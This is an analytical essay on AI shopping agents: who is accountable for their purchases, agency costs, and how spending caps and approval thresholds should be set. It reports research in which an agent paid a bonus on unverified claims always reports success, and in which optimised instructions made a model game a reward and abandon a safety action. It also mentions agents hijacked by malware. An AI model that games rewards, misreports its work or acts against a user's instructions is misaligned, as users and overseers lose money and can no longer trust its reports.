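# AI agents that spend money: how much judgment to delegate, and who is accountable for what they buy

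## What it means for an AI agent to buy something

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that takes a goal in ordinary language and works towards it through a series of its own actions, such as opening web pages, filling in forms and calling other software. An agent that can make purchases is called a shopping agent. With a card number or a digital wallet, it can find a product, pick a seller, check out and pay, and the person whose money it spends may never see the website. The industry calls this agentic commerce. Automatic spending is much older. A standing order for cat food renews itself, and an investor's limit order buys shares with nobody watching. In both cases a person has already decided exactly what to buy, and the machine only supplies the timing, whereas an agent makes some of the choice itself. Deciding how much of the choice to give it, and who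 is accountable when it chooses badly, is harder than processing the payment.

### One booking, step by step

Suppose a user asks her agent for a refundable hotel room under $400, and the agent books a non-refundable one at $380. She is the funder, because the money is hers, and the operator, because she set up, instructed and runs the agent. Economists and lawyers would call her the principal, the party on whose behalf another acts. In business, the funder and the operator are often different parties, as when a travel agency runs an agent that charges a client company's card. The provider is the company that supplies the agent or the model behind it, such as OpenAI. The merchant is the hotel or booking site, and the issuer is the bank that gave the user her card. A card network such as Visa or Mastercard carries messages between the merchant's bank and the issuer and writes the rules that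 both banks follow.

A purchase starts when the user types a one-sentence instruction, which usually goes only to the provider's servers. The sentence sets two conditions, a price and a cancellation term, and leaves out much else, such as the neighbourhood, the noise, and whether the $400 includes tax. The agent then reads listings on hotel and booking sites, where the merchant controls what appears, in what order, and how far down the page the cancellation terms are. Hotels commonly sell the same room at two rates, with the refundable one more expensive, so the agent may well have seen both before choosing. It may have picked the cheaper rate because it misread the terms, or because it found no refundable room under $400 and gave the price priority over the cancellation term. The merchant sees only that somebody selected the cheaper rate. Any record of the reason is with the provider, or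 with the operator if she keeps logs.

At checkout the agent enters her name and dates and ticks a box to accept the hotel's terms, including the no-refund clause. It is far from clear whether that click binds a user who has never visited the site. The law firm Sheppard Mullin, in *When AI Clicks "Pay"* (2026), advises merchants to make sure that either a human agrees to the terms or the user has expressly authorized the agent to accept them. Payment takes a few seconds. The merchant sends the card number, or a payment token (a substitute number, usually restricted in use), through its own bank and the card network to the card's issuer. The issuer sees the hotel's name, its line of business and the $380 charge, but ordinarily nothing about refunds or what the user asked for. It approves the payment after checking that the card is good, that the account can cover the charge and that the pattern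 does not look like fraud.

The hotel holds the room as booked, but the user's trip falls through. She asks for a refund, and the hotel cites the terms her agent accepted. She can then go to her card issuer, which may start a chargeback, the reversal of a card payment after a dispute, normally at the merchant's cost. The issuer has the hotel's record of a valid booking and the user's complaint. But the agent's provider holds the instruction that would show what she asked for, and the provider is not a party to an ordinary card payment.

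Customers will not always complain to whoever made the mistake. Matt Maher, founder of the research firm M7 Innovations, said on a conference panel that if his agent bought an unwanted blazer from the Gap, he would probably complain to the Gap and expect a refund, regardless of the terms and conditions (Kahn 2026, *AI shopping agents are coming. No one is ready for them*).

### Degrees of discretion

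How the booking went depended on how much the user had left the agent to decide. The agent's discretion is the set of purchases it may make without asking, which can range from none to nearly all.

| Degree | What the person still decides | What happens to the hotel booking |
|---|---|---|
| The agent recommends | Which room, and whether to book | She reads the listing and books for herself |
| It fills a cart | Whether to check out | The wrong rate waits in the cart until she goes through checkout |
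| It buys after approval | Yes or no to one finished order | She catches the mistake if the approval screen shows the cancellation terms |
| It buys within preset conditions | The conditions, in advance | The booking goes through if price is the only condition that software checks |
| It pursues a goal freely | The goal ("sort out my trip") | She learns the terms from the confirmation email, or when she tries to cancel |

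Other writers divide the scale differently. *Preference Is Not Permission* (Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan, 2026) ranks five actions (recommend, shortlist, cart, checkout, purchase) and counts an agent as having committed from the cart upwards, because from there it acts inside the transaction instead of only advising. For the person who delegates, the paper simplifies this to three levels: don't buy, confirm first, and buy automatically. Sheppard Mullin classifies systems by where the human decides. In "assisted" shopping, the user approves each payment. In semi-agentic systems, the user sets conditions and the software buys when they are met, as with a price tracker that places an order once the price drops far enough. Beyond those are agents that receive only goals.

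All these scales have a dividing line between buying after approval and buying within preset conditions. At levels below that line, a human decides on the purchase at the moment of payment, while at levels above it she decided earlier and knew less, because she had not yet seen the room. Sheppard Mullin notes that payments law is based on the assumption that a human decides at the moment of payment.

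Wagman (2026) argues in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* that the break will not hold anyone back for long, and should not, because an agent that needs approval for every purchase is "a faster checkout button, not an agent". This argument seems too hasty to me.

An agent that compares two hundred hotel rooms and brings back one for approval has done most of the work, and the user needs only ten seconds to approve it. Wagman's argument about volume is stronger. Spending ten seconds on every carton of milk is a nuisance, and a person who approves forty orders a week will soon stop reading them.

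### Four ways to go wrong

When a person finds an unwelcome hotel charge on her statement, any of four things may have gone wrong, and she cannot tell which from the statement alone.

A thief may have used her stolen card number, or taken control of her agent, to book himself a room without her authorization. Norman Menz, who heads the security company Flare, warned Kahn's panel of criminals who hijack other people's agents and of criminals who run their own agents on stolen identities. Or the agent may have exceeded its authority by paying $430 when she had set a limit of $400. The $380 room is a misjudged purchase. The agent had valid authority to pay and the merchant delivered what the agent ordered, but the order does not match the user's instructions or interests. Lastly, the merchant may fail to deliver. For example, the agent books the refundable room she wanted, but the hotel has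 given it away by the time she arrives at midnight.

Theft, a breached limit and non-delivery can each be proved by checking who used the card, what the cap was, or whether there was a room. A misjudged purchase is harder to prove because it depends on what the user wanted, which may not be recorded anywhere. The hotel case is easy in this respect because the user explicitly said "refundable". If she had asked only for a nice room under $400, she might be just as annoyed but would have much less evidence that the agent had chosen badly.

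The boundaries between these failures can shift. "Refundable" typed into a chat is an instruction, and an agent that ignores it misjudges. If the user could instead set it as a condition that her wallet checks before paying, the same booking would breach a limit, and the wallet could refuse it. Manipulation can also look like misjudgment. Sheppard Mullin describes malware that distorts a user's preferences, so that the agent follows every preset rule and still buys what the attacker wants. The purchase looks ordinary to the issuer, while the user thinks the agent chose badly.

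People will also mislabel their agents' mistakes. In another of the firm's examples, an agent misinterprets its user's request and buys a more expensive product than she wanted. She calls the charge unauthorized, but the bank and the merchant regard it as a valid order from her agent. No settled rule determines who is right. Courtney Robinson of the open-finance company Akoya told the same panel that liability for unintended purchases is "being negotiated company to company".

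### Permission to pay and permission to judge

Wagman gives a larger example than the hotel booking. A user asks an agent to plan a family holiday for $5,000. The agent books non-refundable flights on the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. It also accepts a counteroffer in which the airline's own agent removes the checked bags without saying so. Every payment was authorized, and every merchant delivered what it sold. She argues that "authorization to spend is not authorization to judge", and that payment systems can verify only the first.

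The reason is that each permission depends on different information. An issuer deciding whether an agent may pay needs the card, the amount, the merchant and perhaps a cap, and it has all of these. Somebody deciding whether the agent chose as it should has to compare the order with what the user said, and then with what she would have said about things she never mentioned. A mandate, a record of what the user told the agent to buy and on what conditions, supplies some of that information. Wagman's example of a useful condition is "nothing nonrefundable without asking me", which would have saved the $380. But she grants that even a cryptographic signature proves only what the user authorized, not that the agent understood the user.

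Shimizu and colleagues formalize this distinction. They write φ(p, u) for how well product p fits the preferences of user u, on a scale from 0 to 1, and π(p, e, u) for the furthest action the agent may appropriately take without asking, given the evidence e about the product and the terms of sale. They claim that a high φ does not imply a high π. For example, an agent may know that a shopper dislikes stiff, narrow shoes and find a discounted wide-toed sneaker that suits her very well. Whether it may buy the pair without asking still depends on whether the product information settles her concern, whether she can return the shoes, how the price compares with her usual limit, and whether there is a real need to hurry. Shimizu and colleagues treat the agent's technical power to transact, which they call credential authority, as a separate matter and take it as given.

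In the hotel case, the agent had credential authority, and φ may also have been high, since the room could have been quiet, central and handsome. But π was lower because nobody could undo the booking, and the user had specifically asked for a refundable room. If no refundable room under $400 existed, the agent was free to recommend the $380 room or ask the user about it, but not to buy it.

### How much agents buy in late 2026

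So far, it doesn't mean much for an AI agent to buy something. OpenAI first tried Instant Checkout, which let ChatGPT users complete a purchase inside the chat, but shelved it earlier in the year. Melissa Bridgeford, who runs a company that makes rival shopping agents, told Kahn's panel in June that the change of course led Walmart and other early retailers to pull out. Maher gave a more general explanation, saying that security protocols get in an agent's way, common standards are missing, and some retailers block outside agents. In November OpenAI tried again with ChatGPT Wallet, which asks the user to approve every purchase.

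The most quoted figures on what people would let an agent do come from *Talk to my AI agent* (Oteh, Wright and colleagues, 2026), an online survey by the consulting firm Accenture of 25,590 consumers in 16 countries, conducted between 7 and 22 January 2026. Of these consumers, 74% would instruct an agent to perform set tasks such as negotiating a deal, renewing a subscription or reordering. Only 32% would let it choose a purchase within a budget and stated preferences, and they would still check the choice before approving payment. Just 9% would let it complete purchases by itself within boundaries they had set. Shimizu and colleagues, who cite a news article on the survey, round the 9% to about one in ten.

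The survey defines a set task as one in which the agent acts strictly on instructions, so the 74% figure measures people's wish to be rid of chores and is little evidence of how much discretion they would give an agent. The report gives the same percentage for a different question, whether people would trust a personal agent more than their best friend to make a purchase for them. That answer is hard to interpret, since so few of the same respondents would let the agent buy alone.

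Willingness also varies with the purchase. Openness to autonomous buying reaches 12.5% for recurring services such as insurance and utilities. Oteh and colleagues found that willingness falls most steeply for lifestyle goods and travel as autonomy rises. One interviewee in Hong Kong would happily let an agent buy detergent and even plane tickets, but wanted to choose the hotel room personally for its view and feel.

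These answers concern a hypothetical agent and were collected by a firm that advises companies on preparing for real ones. Other surveys found less enthusiasm. When Gartner (2026) asked 322 American consumers in the same month, 31% were willing to let AI even narrow the choice of household supplies. Oteh and colleagues put openness to some form of collaboration with an agent at 85%. The samples and questions differ too much to average the two figures.

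Figures on what people have actually done are newer and lower. The software company Salesforce surveyed more than 2,500 consumers in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. *Salesforce* (2026), an article in the Greek business paper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, reports that 31% had tried a personal AI agent and that 19% of those users had used it at the payment stage, or about 6% of everyone surveyed. Salesforce's Caila Schwartz put the share of shoppers who have had an agent buy for them at about 8%, which is close to the survey figure, in a 28 November interview that KTVU's *Black Friday online orders up 5% as AI, social shopping surge* draws on. However, 36% of agent users say they have set up a separate credit card for the agent, nearly twice the share who have used one to pay. Either many of those cards are unused or respondents interpreted the questions loosely. It is believable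 that users would be this cautious, since 73% of consumers in the survey were not ready to trust an agent with their card details.

Much larger numbers circulated after the Thanksgiving sales, but most of them measure something other than purchases made by agents. According to Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026), traffic from AI sources to American retail sites rose 91% in a year, and those visits led to a purchase 72% more often than other visits did. Adobe counts people who click a link in a chatbot or AI browser and land on a shop's page. As Search Engine Journal's *Cyber Monday AI Visits Converted 72% Better Than Other Traffic* (2026) points out, the release doesn't give AI sources' share of visits or revenue, so that share could still be very small despite the increase.

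Sources disagree even on the direction of the effect. *KI-Shopping* (2026), from the German trade site etailment, compares Adobe's result with one from the analytics firm Quantum Metric, which found that 3.01% of AI-referred visits ended in a purchase in the five days before Cyber Monday, against 3.82% of all retail visits. Shopify, whose software runs online shops, reported 6.6 times as many orders through AI channels as a year earlier, but also didn't say how many of these orders agents placed on their own. Etailment reports that automated shopping agents still generate far fewer orders than human buyers. Meta's Muse may be the leading agent. The Agile Brand Guide's *Yesterday's Marketing Technology & AI News* (2026) credits it with 53% of AI agent orders, based on a count by the fraud-prevention company Forter, but that share doesn't show how many orders there were.

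## Agency costs when the agent is software

Few AI agents buy anything on their own yet, but handing a budget to someone else is an old problem. Adam Smith wrote in 1776 that the directors of joint-stock companies, who manage other people's money, would never watch it as anxiously as partners watch their own. Economists call this the principal–agent problem. The standard account is *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976), which focuses on shareholders and managers. It defines an agency relationship as a contract under which one or more people (the principals) engage another person (the agent) to perform a service and delegate some decision-making authority to that person. If both sides pursue their own interests, there is good reason to believe the agent will not always do what is best for the principal.

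In Jensen and Meckling's model, a manager who owns the whole firm pays a full dollar for each dollar of carpet in his office. Once he sells 5% of the shares, it costs him only 95 cents, so he buys a thicker carpet. They suspect the bigger problem is that, as his stake shrinks, he has less reason to do the hard work of looking for profitable new ventures. A shopping agent doesn't buy itself office perks, but it can also search too little.

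### Three costs and a $10,000 budget

Jensen and Meckling divide agency costs into monitoring, bonding and residual loss. Monitoring is what the principal spends on watching and restricting the agent. Budget limits and operating rules count as monitoring, and so does a cap on an AI agent's card. Bonding is what the agent spends to guarantee good behaviour, or to ensure that the principal is compensated for bad behaviour. A manager might pay for an audit or accept limits on his own authority. Those limits are a cost because they also rule out some good decisions. Residual loss is what the principal still loses when the agent makes decisions she would not have made herself.

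Suppose a company lets an agent buy $10,000 of office supplies a month, in 200 orders of $50 (all figures are invented). Without review, the agent gets 12 of these orders wrong, and the company can neither use nor return the goods. An employee who costs $40 an hour can review an order before payment in three minutes, for $2. To reassure customers, the agent's provider restricts it to vetted sellers. This creates a bonding cost, which the company bears as $40 a month in missed bargains.

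If an employee reviews only the 50 riskiest of an AI agent's orders, such as those from unfamiliar sellers, she finds nine of the 12 mistakes. Reviewing every order takes her ten hours, and she finds 11, because it is hard to keep reading closely after many similar orders.

| Monitoring | Review | Bonding | Residual loss | Total agency cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $40 | $600 | $640 |
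| The 50 riskiest orders | $100 | $40 | $150 | $290 |
| All 200 orders | $400 | $40 | $50 | $490 |

Going from 50 reviews to 200 costs another $300 and saves $100, so the company should accept three bad orders a month. Jensen and Meckling likewise assume that each extra dollar of monitoring restrains the manager less than the one before. They also warn against calling the remaining cost waste, since obedience always costs something. The fair comparison is with doing the job by hand. If the employee needs five minutes to place an order herself, 200 orders cost about $667, so delegation with selective checks saves the company a good deal, while delegation with no checks saves hardly anything, even before the provider's fee.

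The best amount of checking also falls as the agent improves. If it made two mistakes a month instead of 12, no review would cost $140 in total and selective review about $165. These calculations assume small orders. A single $8,000 mistake would change the results, so the size of spending limits needs its own analysis.

### Hidden action and informative signals

The company in the example can recognize a bad order, but often a principal sees only a disappointing result and cannot tell whether the agent was careless or unlucky. Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, studied this problem of hidden action. In his model, the agent dislikes effort but chooses how much to make, and the outcome depends on both his effort and luck. The principal sees the outcome but not the effort. If she could see his effort, she would pay him for the right amount of it. Because she cannot, she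 has to tie his pay to the outcome, so he bears risk from events he does not control.

Better information reduces this problem. Holmstrom's example is a repairman whose pay depends on how long a machine runs. If the owner can find out which component failed, she should pay him more when it was one outside his control. In general, an additional signal y is worthless only when the joint probability of x and y splits into two factors:

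f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) · h(x; a)

Effort appears only in the factor that leaves out y, so x already contains everything that y could reveal about effort. A signal that adds information about effort, however noisy, can make both parties better off if it costs nothing to collect. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb point out in *The Informativeness Principle Without the First-Order Approach* (2018) that this result rests on a technical assumption about how the agent's choice can be calculated, but using such signals is sensible enough as practical advice.

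When an agent books a $380 hotel room, a bank statement that repeats the price adds nothing to what the user knows. A log of the rates on the page at the time of booking is more useful. If it lists a refundable room at $395, the agent was at fault, not the market. The agent's own report of how hard it searched is much less informative. In the model in *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026), an agent that earns a bonus based on unverified claims always reports success.

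### Cheap but unsuitable

Price is the easiest part of a purchase to measure, but judging the agent by it can be worse than not rewarding performance at all, as Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) explain in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. One of their examples is teachers' pay. If pay depends on test scores, teachers will work harder on what the tests cover and neglect to foster curiosity, creative thinking and clear writing. They may also cheat, as did a South Carolina teacher who was caught in 1989 passing the answers to her students.

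Applied to shopping, their model has an agent who divides his attention between price, t₁, and suitability, t₂. The principal pays a flat wage plus α₁ for each unit of measured performance on price and α₂ for each unit on suitability. Assuming that the errors in the two measurements are independent, she should choose the rates that maximize

B(t₁, t₂) − C(t₁ + t₂) − ½r(α₁²σ₁² + α₂²σ₂²)

where B is the benefit to her, C the cost of attention to him, r his aversion to risk, and σ₁² and σ₂² the noise in each measurement. When suitability is nearly impossible to measure, σ₂² is enormous and α₂ has to be close to zero. Any reward for price then draws attention away from suitability, because an hour costs the agent the same wherever he spends it. The best α₁ may also be zero, which leaves a flat wage. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a similar result by Farrell and Shapiro, in which a contract with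 a price clause can be worse than no contract because it weakens the seller's reason to supply quality.

A provider that tunes its agent to maximize "money saved" takes the same risk. Computing time spent comparing prices can't be used to read cancellation terms, and the provider's dashboard records the non-refundable room as a success. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest using constraints where incentives would distort behavior. They find that an employer should restrict an employee's outside activities most severely when the main work is hard to measure. A rule against non-refundable bookings similarly constrains a shopping agent without requiring anyone to measure suitability. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) describes moving from models of performance pay to this wider view, in which firms rely heavily on instruments other than money.

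### Punishing an agent that owns nothing

A company that employs a human buyer doesn't need to check many orders. Holmstrom notes that if checks are accurate and penalties can be high, even a tiny probability of a check will keep the agent honest. A buyer who could gain $50 by cheating and has a 5% chance of being caught will behave if the penalty exceeds $1,000. But Holmstrom's model limits penalties to the agent's wealth, and a program has no wealth. Checking 5% of its orders corrects about 5% of its mistakes without deterring any others, though the results can still show the operator what to fix.

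Paying the agent fails for much the same reason. Su argues that a reward works as an incentive only if it changes what the agent can do or get, and a program cannot spend a bonus. Harris and Raviv (1979) showed that monitoring a risk-neutral agent brings no gain, and software may seem to be such an agent. But the usual arrangement for a risk-neutral agent is to let it keep the profits and bear the losses, and a program that wastes $5,000 on a family holiday cannot bear the loss.

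Dismissal still has some use. Jensen and Meckling expect a manager to stray further from the owners' interests the more it costs to replace him, and a user can cancel a subscription in a minute. Cancelling doesn't deter the agent, and it removes a bad one only if the user switches to a different model, because a fresh copy of the same model will tend to repeat the mistake. Switching is also harder if the old agent has learned the user's sizes, allergies and favourite airlines. Reputation has a similar weakness because it attaches to the provider's brand, and the provider can replace the model behind the brand overnight.

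A posted bond deters mistakes and compensates for them, and the compensation does not depend on the agent caring about anything. If the provider deposits $10,000 against its agent's mistakes, the user gets her money back, and the provider has a reason to prevent the next mistake. Insurance can also compensate her. A lawsuit, like a bond, needs a party with assets. In *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, Gabison and Xian (2025) set out the argument for suing providers, which is that users are badly placed to detect a defect in an agent and often cannot repair it. They add that providers resist liability because they cannot foresee how customers will use their agents.

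### The provider's hidden choice

All these remedies, if they work at all, act on a company or person behind the agent. The provider is the most important of these because it decides, unseen by the user, which model handles her request and how much computing it uses. Providers measure computing in tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. A provider that charges by the token profits from long-winded reasoning, and it can also raise its margin by secretly using a cheaper model.

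Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, model this choice. In their model the supplier picks a model and spends x tokens on the task, and quality rises quickly at first and then levels off:

q = M(1 − e^(−kx))

When the model spends x tokens on a task, the quality of its output is q = M(1 − e^(−kx)), where M is the best quality it can reach and k is how fast it gets there. The customer sees only q and pays the supplier a share α of its value. Each token costs the supplier c, so the supplier keeps αq − cx. It does no work unless α exceeds τ = c/(Mk), and above that point it spends (1/k) · ln(α/τ) tokens.

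Suppose the supplier can choose between a weak, cheap model and a strong, expensive one. Usually the weak model becomes profitable at a lower share, and then there is at most one share at which the supplier switches to the strong model. A customer who offers less gets the weak model and isn't told. In some cases no share is high enough, because the strong model costs more than its extra quality is worth.

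Sreenivas and Larson fitted the curves to small open models answering questions from MATH, a set of mathematics problems, and MMLU-Pro, which covers many subjects. They then had a learning algorithm act as the supplier. In a test on MATH with two of Meta's Llama models, the larger costing four times as much per token, the formula predicted that the supplier would switch to the larger model at a share of 36.7%, and the algorithm learned to switch at 40.9%. The fitted values imply that the customer should pay for the larger model. After paying 36.7%, she keeps quality worth about 45 points of accuracy, compared with 37 under the best deal on the smaller model, where she pays about 14%.

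The result depends on the generous assumptions that checking quality is free, that both sides know the costs and what the task is worth to the customer, and that the tasks are all much alike. A maths answer is right or wrong, but it may take a month to learn whether a pair of shoes was a good purchase, and only the wearer will know. Sreenivas and Larson leave tasks without a known right answer to future work. If the contract pays for low prices because they are easier to check, it brings back the distortion that Holmstrom and Milgrom described. People also don't usually pay for shopping agents through such contracts. Under a flat monthly fee, the provider earns nothing extra from a better purchase, so its only reason to use more computing on one is the fear of losing the subscriber.

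### Do language models respond to incentives?

Models can follow incentives very precisely when the incentives are written into the task. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, built a game in which one agent can pay to uncover a danger that threatens another. The agent either takes a sure reward of 0.35 for its own work or gives it up and pays a fee k to help. Helping earns the team a reward, and the agent gets a stated share of it. In the simplest version, where a script controls the partner, helping is worthwhile for the agent when its share exceeds 0.35 + k.

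Each model made 3,015 decisions. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Nemotron-3 Ultra switched close to the predicted share, with average errors of 0.013, 0.030 and 0.024. Sol never helped just below the break-even point and always helped just above it. Claude Fable 5, however, helped in 97.9% of the decisions where helping left it worse off, although it understood the payoffs perfectly. But it was not generous in general. When both agents played freely, it paid for the information in 55.6% of cases when the fee was zero and in 5.6% when it was 0.15.

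The models' payoffs were only numbers in a prompt, so the experiment tests whether a model acts on an objective it has been given. It provides little evidence about whether a promised reward would make the model try harder. Su came closer to testing that in 240 runs, with two models and 60 tasks of the kind a personal assistant might do. Adding incentive language to the prompt had no detectable effect on success (p = 0.62). Giving the agent more resources raised success on the hardest group of tasks from 60% to 100%, at 4.8 times the cost. Su calculates that the extra spending pays for itself only where success would otherwise be below about 21%. The experiment is small and could have missed a modest effect of wording, but for now an operator with money to spend would do better to spend it on computing than on promised rewards.

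### Does the analogy need a selfish agent?

One can object that this isn't a principal–agent problem, because Jensen and Meckling assume two parties who each pursue their own interests, and software has no interests. It doesn't want perks or get bored reading hotel listings. In Holmstrom's model, the problem disappears if the agent doesn't mind effort up to some limit, and Holmstrom and Milgrom show that incentive pay should be zero when principal and agent share an objective. Gabison and Xian add that anyone who wants to reward or punish an agent has to know what "motivates" it, or assume that it responds as a person would. The same agent may also behave differently when the user rephrases her request.

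The objection is a good reason to give up on bonuses and threats, but the residual loss remains because an agent can pursue the wrong objective without any self-interest. Gabison and Xian observe that it is impractical for any principal to spell out every situation in advance, so the agent has to fill the gaps, and training can teach it to fill them badly. Malenfant used an automatic method to improve the instructions for Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, scoring them by the reward in the game. The team's success rose from 22.2% to 100%, while the share of decisions in which the model paid to uncover the danger fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. The new instructions exploited a pattern in the game, where the most attractive option was always the unsafe one. When Malenfant changed the pattern, success fell to 12.5% in one version and zero in another.

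The user may also be unable to correct the objective. In *Behavioural feasible set*, Park (2026) calls this "stacked delegation", where a company delegates judgment to a system whose limits another company has already set. Park compared versions of Meta's Llama before and after the training that gives a model its values. In a set of business dilemmas, the trained version was much less able to change its recommendation when circumstances justified a change. Training also changed which stakeholders it put first. The dilemmas involved management decisions, not purchases, but a shopping agent gets its defaults in the same way, and its user can rewrite her instructions but can't retrain the model.

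Companies have a safeguard that does not depend on the agent's motives. Fama and Jensen (1983) argued that many kinds of organization, from large corporations to non-profits, separate proposing and carrying out decisions from approving and monitoring them. A manager who refuses to approve a bad order stops it whether the buyer was a greedy or careless person or a program that misread the terms.

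## How much discretion to give: the delegation model

Nobody can usefully pay a program for good purchases or fine it for bad ones, so a person who lets a program spend her money has to control it mainly by choosing what it may buy. Holmström set out an economic model of this situation in his 1978 doctoral thesis and a 1984 article. As Hajiaghayi and Shin describe the model in *Algorithmic Delegated Choice* (2025), the principal picks a set of permitted actions. The agent knows something about the circumstances that she does not, and it takes whichever permitted action it likes best. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) shows that when the principal cannot commit to payments that depend on what happens, her contracting problem reduces to choosing that set.

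The set can be defined by any condition that somebody can check before payment. "Hotel rooms under $400" is one set, and "refundable hotel rooms under $400" is a smaller one that would have excluded the $380 booking. A larger set lets the agent make more use of what it finds in the listings but leaves more room for bad choices. The mathematics is simplest when the only decision is an amount of money.

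### Where to put the cap

Suppose the right amount to spend, θ, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The agent sees θ but prefers to spend θ + b, where b is a constant overspend. This bias might come from a commission for the provider, or from training that taught the agent to treat expensive as good. If the agent spends a, the principal loses (a − θ)². Doubling the error therefore quadruples her loss, and spending too little is as bad for her as spending too much by the same amount.

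She sets a cap c. When θ is below c − b, the agent spends θ + b and she loses b². When θ is higher, the agent spends c and she loses (c − θ)². Her average loss is

L(c) = b²(c − b) + b³/3 + (1 − c)³/3

The slope of this function is b² − (1 − c)², which is zero when c = 1 − b. With that cap, the loss is

L = b² − 4b³/3, for b up to 1/2

The best cap can also be found without calculus. The cap matters only when it binds, and the agent then spends exactly the cap, so the cap should equal the average need in those cases. If needs range from $0 to $1,000 and the agent would spend $200 more than needed without a cap, the best cap is $800. It binds when the need is above $600, and needs in that range average $800.

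With this cap, the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is about $171, compared with $200 with no cap and $289 if the principal gave the agent no choice and always bought $500 worth. The cap improves on no cap only modestly because six times in ten the need is below $600, so the cap does nothing and the agent overspends by the full $200. A user who needs $100 of printer paper still gets $300 worth. A better agent would help her far more than a better cap, since halving the overspend to $100 would reduce the typical error to $93.

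AI agents also make mistakes that lean in no particular direction. Suppose these add a random error with an average of zero and a variance of σ², unrelated to the need or the cap. The expected loss rises to b² − 4b³/3 + σ². The fixed $500 purchase has a loss of 1/12 and requires no judgment, so delegation stops paying when

σ² > 1/12 − b² + 4b³/3

For an overspend of $200, the break-even point is a typical random error of $232, or somewhat more if the cap also blocks some of the upward errors.

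| Overspend | Best cap | Typical error with that cap | Random error at which delegation stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000 | $0 | $289 |
| $100 | $900 | $93 | $273 |
| $200 | $800 | $171 | $232 |
| $300 | $700 | $232 | $171 |
| $400 | $600 | $273 | $93 |
| $500 | $500 | $289 | $0 |

The caps in the table follow Holmström's general result that an agent should have more discretion the closer its preferences are to the principal's. At an overspend of $500, the agent always spends exactly the cap, so the user is delegating no judgment. The last column favors the agent because the alternative, a fixed $500 purchase, is weak. A user who could do the job herself in ten minutes with small errors should expect much more from an agent before she delegates it.

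### Setting limits without knowing the odds

The $800 figure depends on every need between $0 and $1,000 being equally likely, but the case for having a cap depends less on that assumption. Alonso and Matouschek find that a single range of permitted decisions is best when the agent's preferences are close enough to the principal's. *Relational delegation* (2007), which studies repeated dealings where the principal can only partly commit to a rule, similarly finds that if the agent's bias is small, the best rule allows any decision below a threshold, for any smooth distribution of needs. The user therefore needs to know how likely different needs are only to decide where to set the threshold.

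Someone who has just started using an agent may know the range of possible needs but not how often each arises. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a principal in this position who judges a rule by its worst case. If she has to pick one fixed rule, full discretion is optimal for b up to 1/2, and beyond that she should fix the purchase in advance. Rules between these extremes do no better, because any fixed rule that responds to the agent's information leaves her with the full overspend, or worse, at some level of need.

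This is only a weak argument against caps. With an overspend of $200, the worst error is $200 under both full discretion and the $800 cap, which leaves a $1,000 need $200 short. Only a cap below $800 makes the worst case worse. A user who suspects an overspend of about $200 and is unsure of the odds can therefore set the $800 cap, since it leaves her worst case unchanged and helps if her needs are spread evenly.

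Random limits do better than any fixed rule. In an example by He and colleagues, converted to dollars, the agent overspends by $500. A random rule requires it to spend exactly $250 one time in three and otherwise lets it spend anything from $500 to $1,000. The two limits fail at different levels of need, so the worst typical error falls from $500 to $433. The best random rule lowers it to $408. That rule always offers a default amount, forbids amounts just above it, and sometimes adds a higher range with random limits. The forbidden gap keeps the agent at the default when the need is small, because the next permitted amount is too far above it.

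For an overspend of $200, however, the default is about $198, the gap ends at about $202, and the worst typical error is $198 instead of $200. I doubt that anyone would accept random spending limits to save $2. The same rule remains optimal when the principal knows only an upper limit on the agent's bias, which is a more useful finding because customers rarely know how biased their agents are. This result still depends on the agent being biased only towards spending too much and judging the need correctly.

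### When to ask first

A cap settles everything in advance. The alternative is to have the agent stop and ask about some purchases, which costs a person's time. Asking is worthwhile when

price × error rate × unrecoverable share × share of errors caught > cost of review

The unrecoverable share is the part of the price that the user cannot get back after a mistake. Suppose a review costs $2, the agent gets 3% of purchases wrong, half the price is unrecoverable and the reviewer catches every error. The threshold is then $2 ÷ (0.03 × 0.5 × 1), or about $133. If the reviewer catches only half the errors, the threshold doubles to $267. A careless reviewer should therefore see fewer and more expensive orders than a careful one.

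A threshold set only in dollars leaves out the terms of sale. For a non-refundable hotel room, the unrecoverable share is 100% and the threshold falls to $67, so the agent should have asked about the $380 booking. If cancelling costs 5% of the price, the same agent can book rooms of up to $1,333 without asking.

The rule also explains why selective review was cheapest in the office-supplies example. Each $2 review of a risky order saved $9 on average, but each further review saved only about 67 cents.

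Some mistakes cost more than the purchase price. If an agent pays $15 for the wrong travel permit, the user may lose a $3,000 trip, so the formula should use $3,000 as the cost of the mistake. The formula should also count a reviewer's mistakes, such as rejecting a good order, as part of the cost of review.

A principal who can judge how good a proposed purchase is does not need to look at the alternatives. Hajiaghayi and Shin describe a proof by Jon and Robert Kleinberg that a simple minimum standard for accepting proposals guarantees her, on average, at least half of what she would get if she saw every option herself. In a later version of the model, where she cannot tell how good a proposal is and has to rule options in or out beforehand, no rule guarantees her any fixed fraction of that value.

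### Taking advice or handing over the choice

*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) finds that a principal should usually delegate decisions to a better-informed agent rather than ask for its recommendation and decide herself. Keeping the decision is better only if their conflict of interest is large relative to her uncertainty. A biased agent shades its advice, and she discounts the advice because she knows this, so some of the agent's information is lost. If she delegates, the decision reflects the agent's bias but also uses everything it knows.

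Exact figures from the agent that wants to overspend by $200 are worthless as advice, because it would inflate them and she would know it. It can credibly tell her only whether the need is above or below $100. She then spends $50 if it is below and $550 if it is above, the averages for those two ranges. When the need is exactly $100, the agent would like to spend $300, which is halfway between $50 and $550, so it gains nothing by lying. Her typical error is $247, compared with $200 if she let the agent spend freely and $171 if she let it spend up to the cap.

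Dessein also finds that keeping a veto typically makes the principal worse off unless the conflict of interest is extreme. On its face, this is a reason not to use an approval screen. An agent that expects a veto can tailor its proposals to what will pass, so the principal again loses information that she delegated to obtain.

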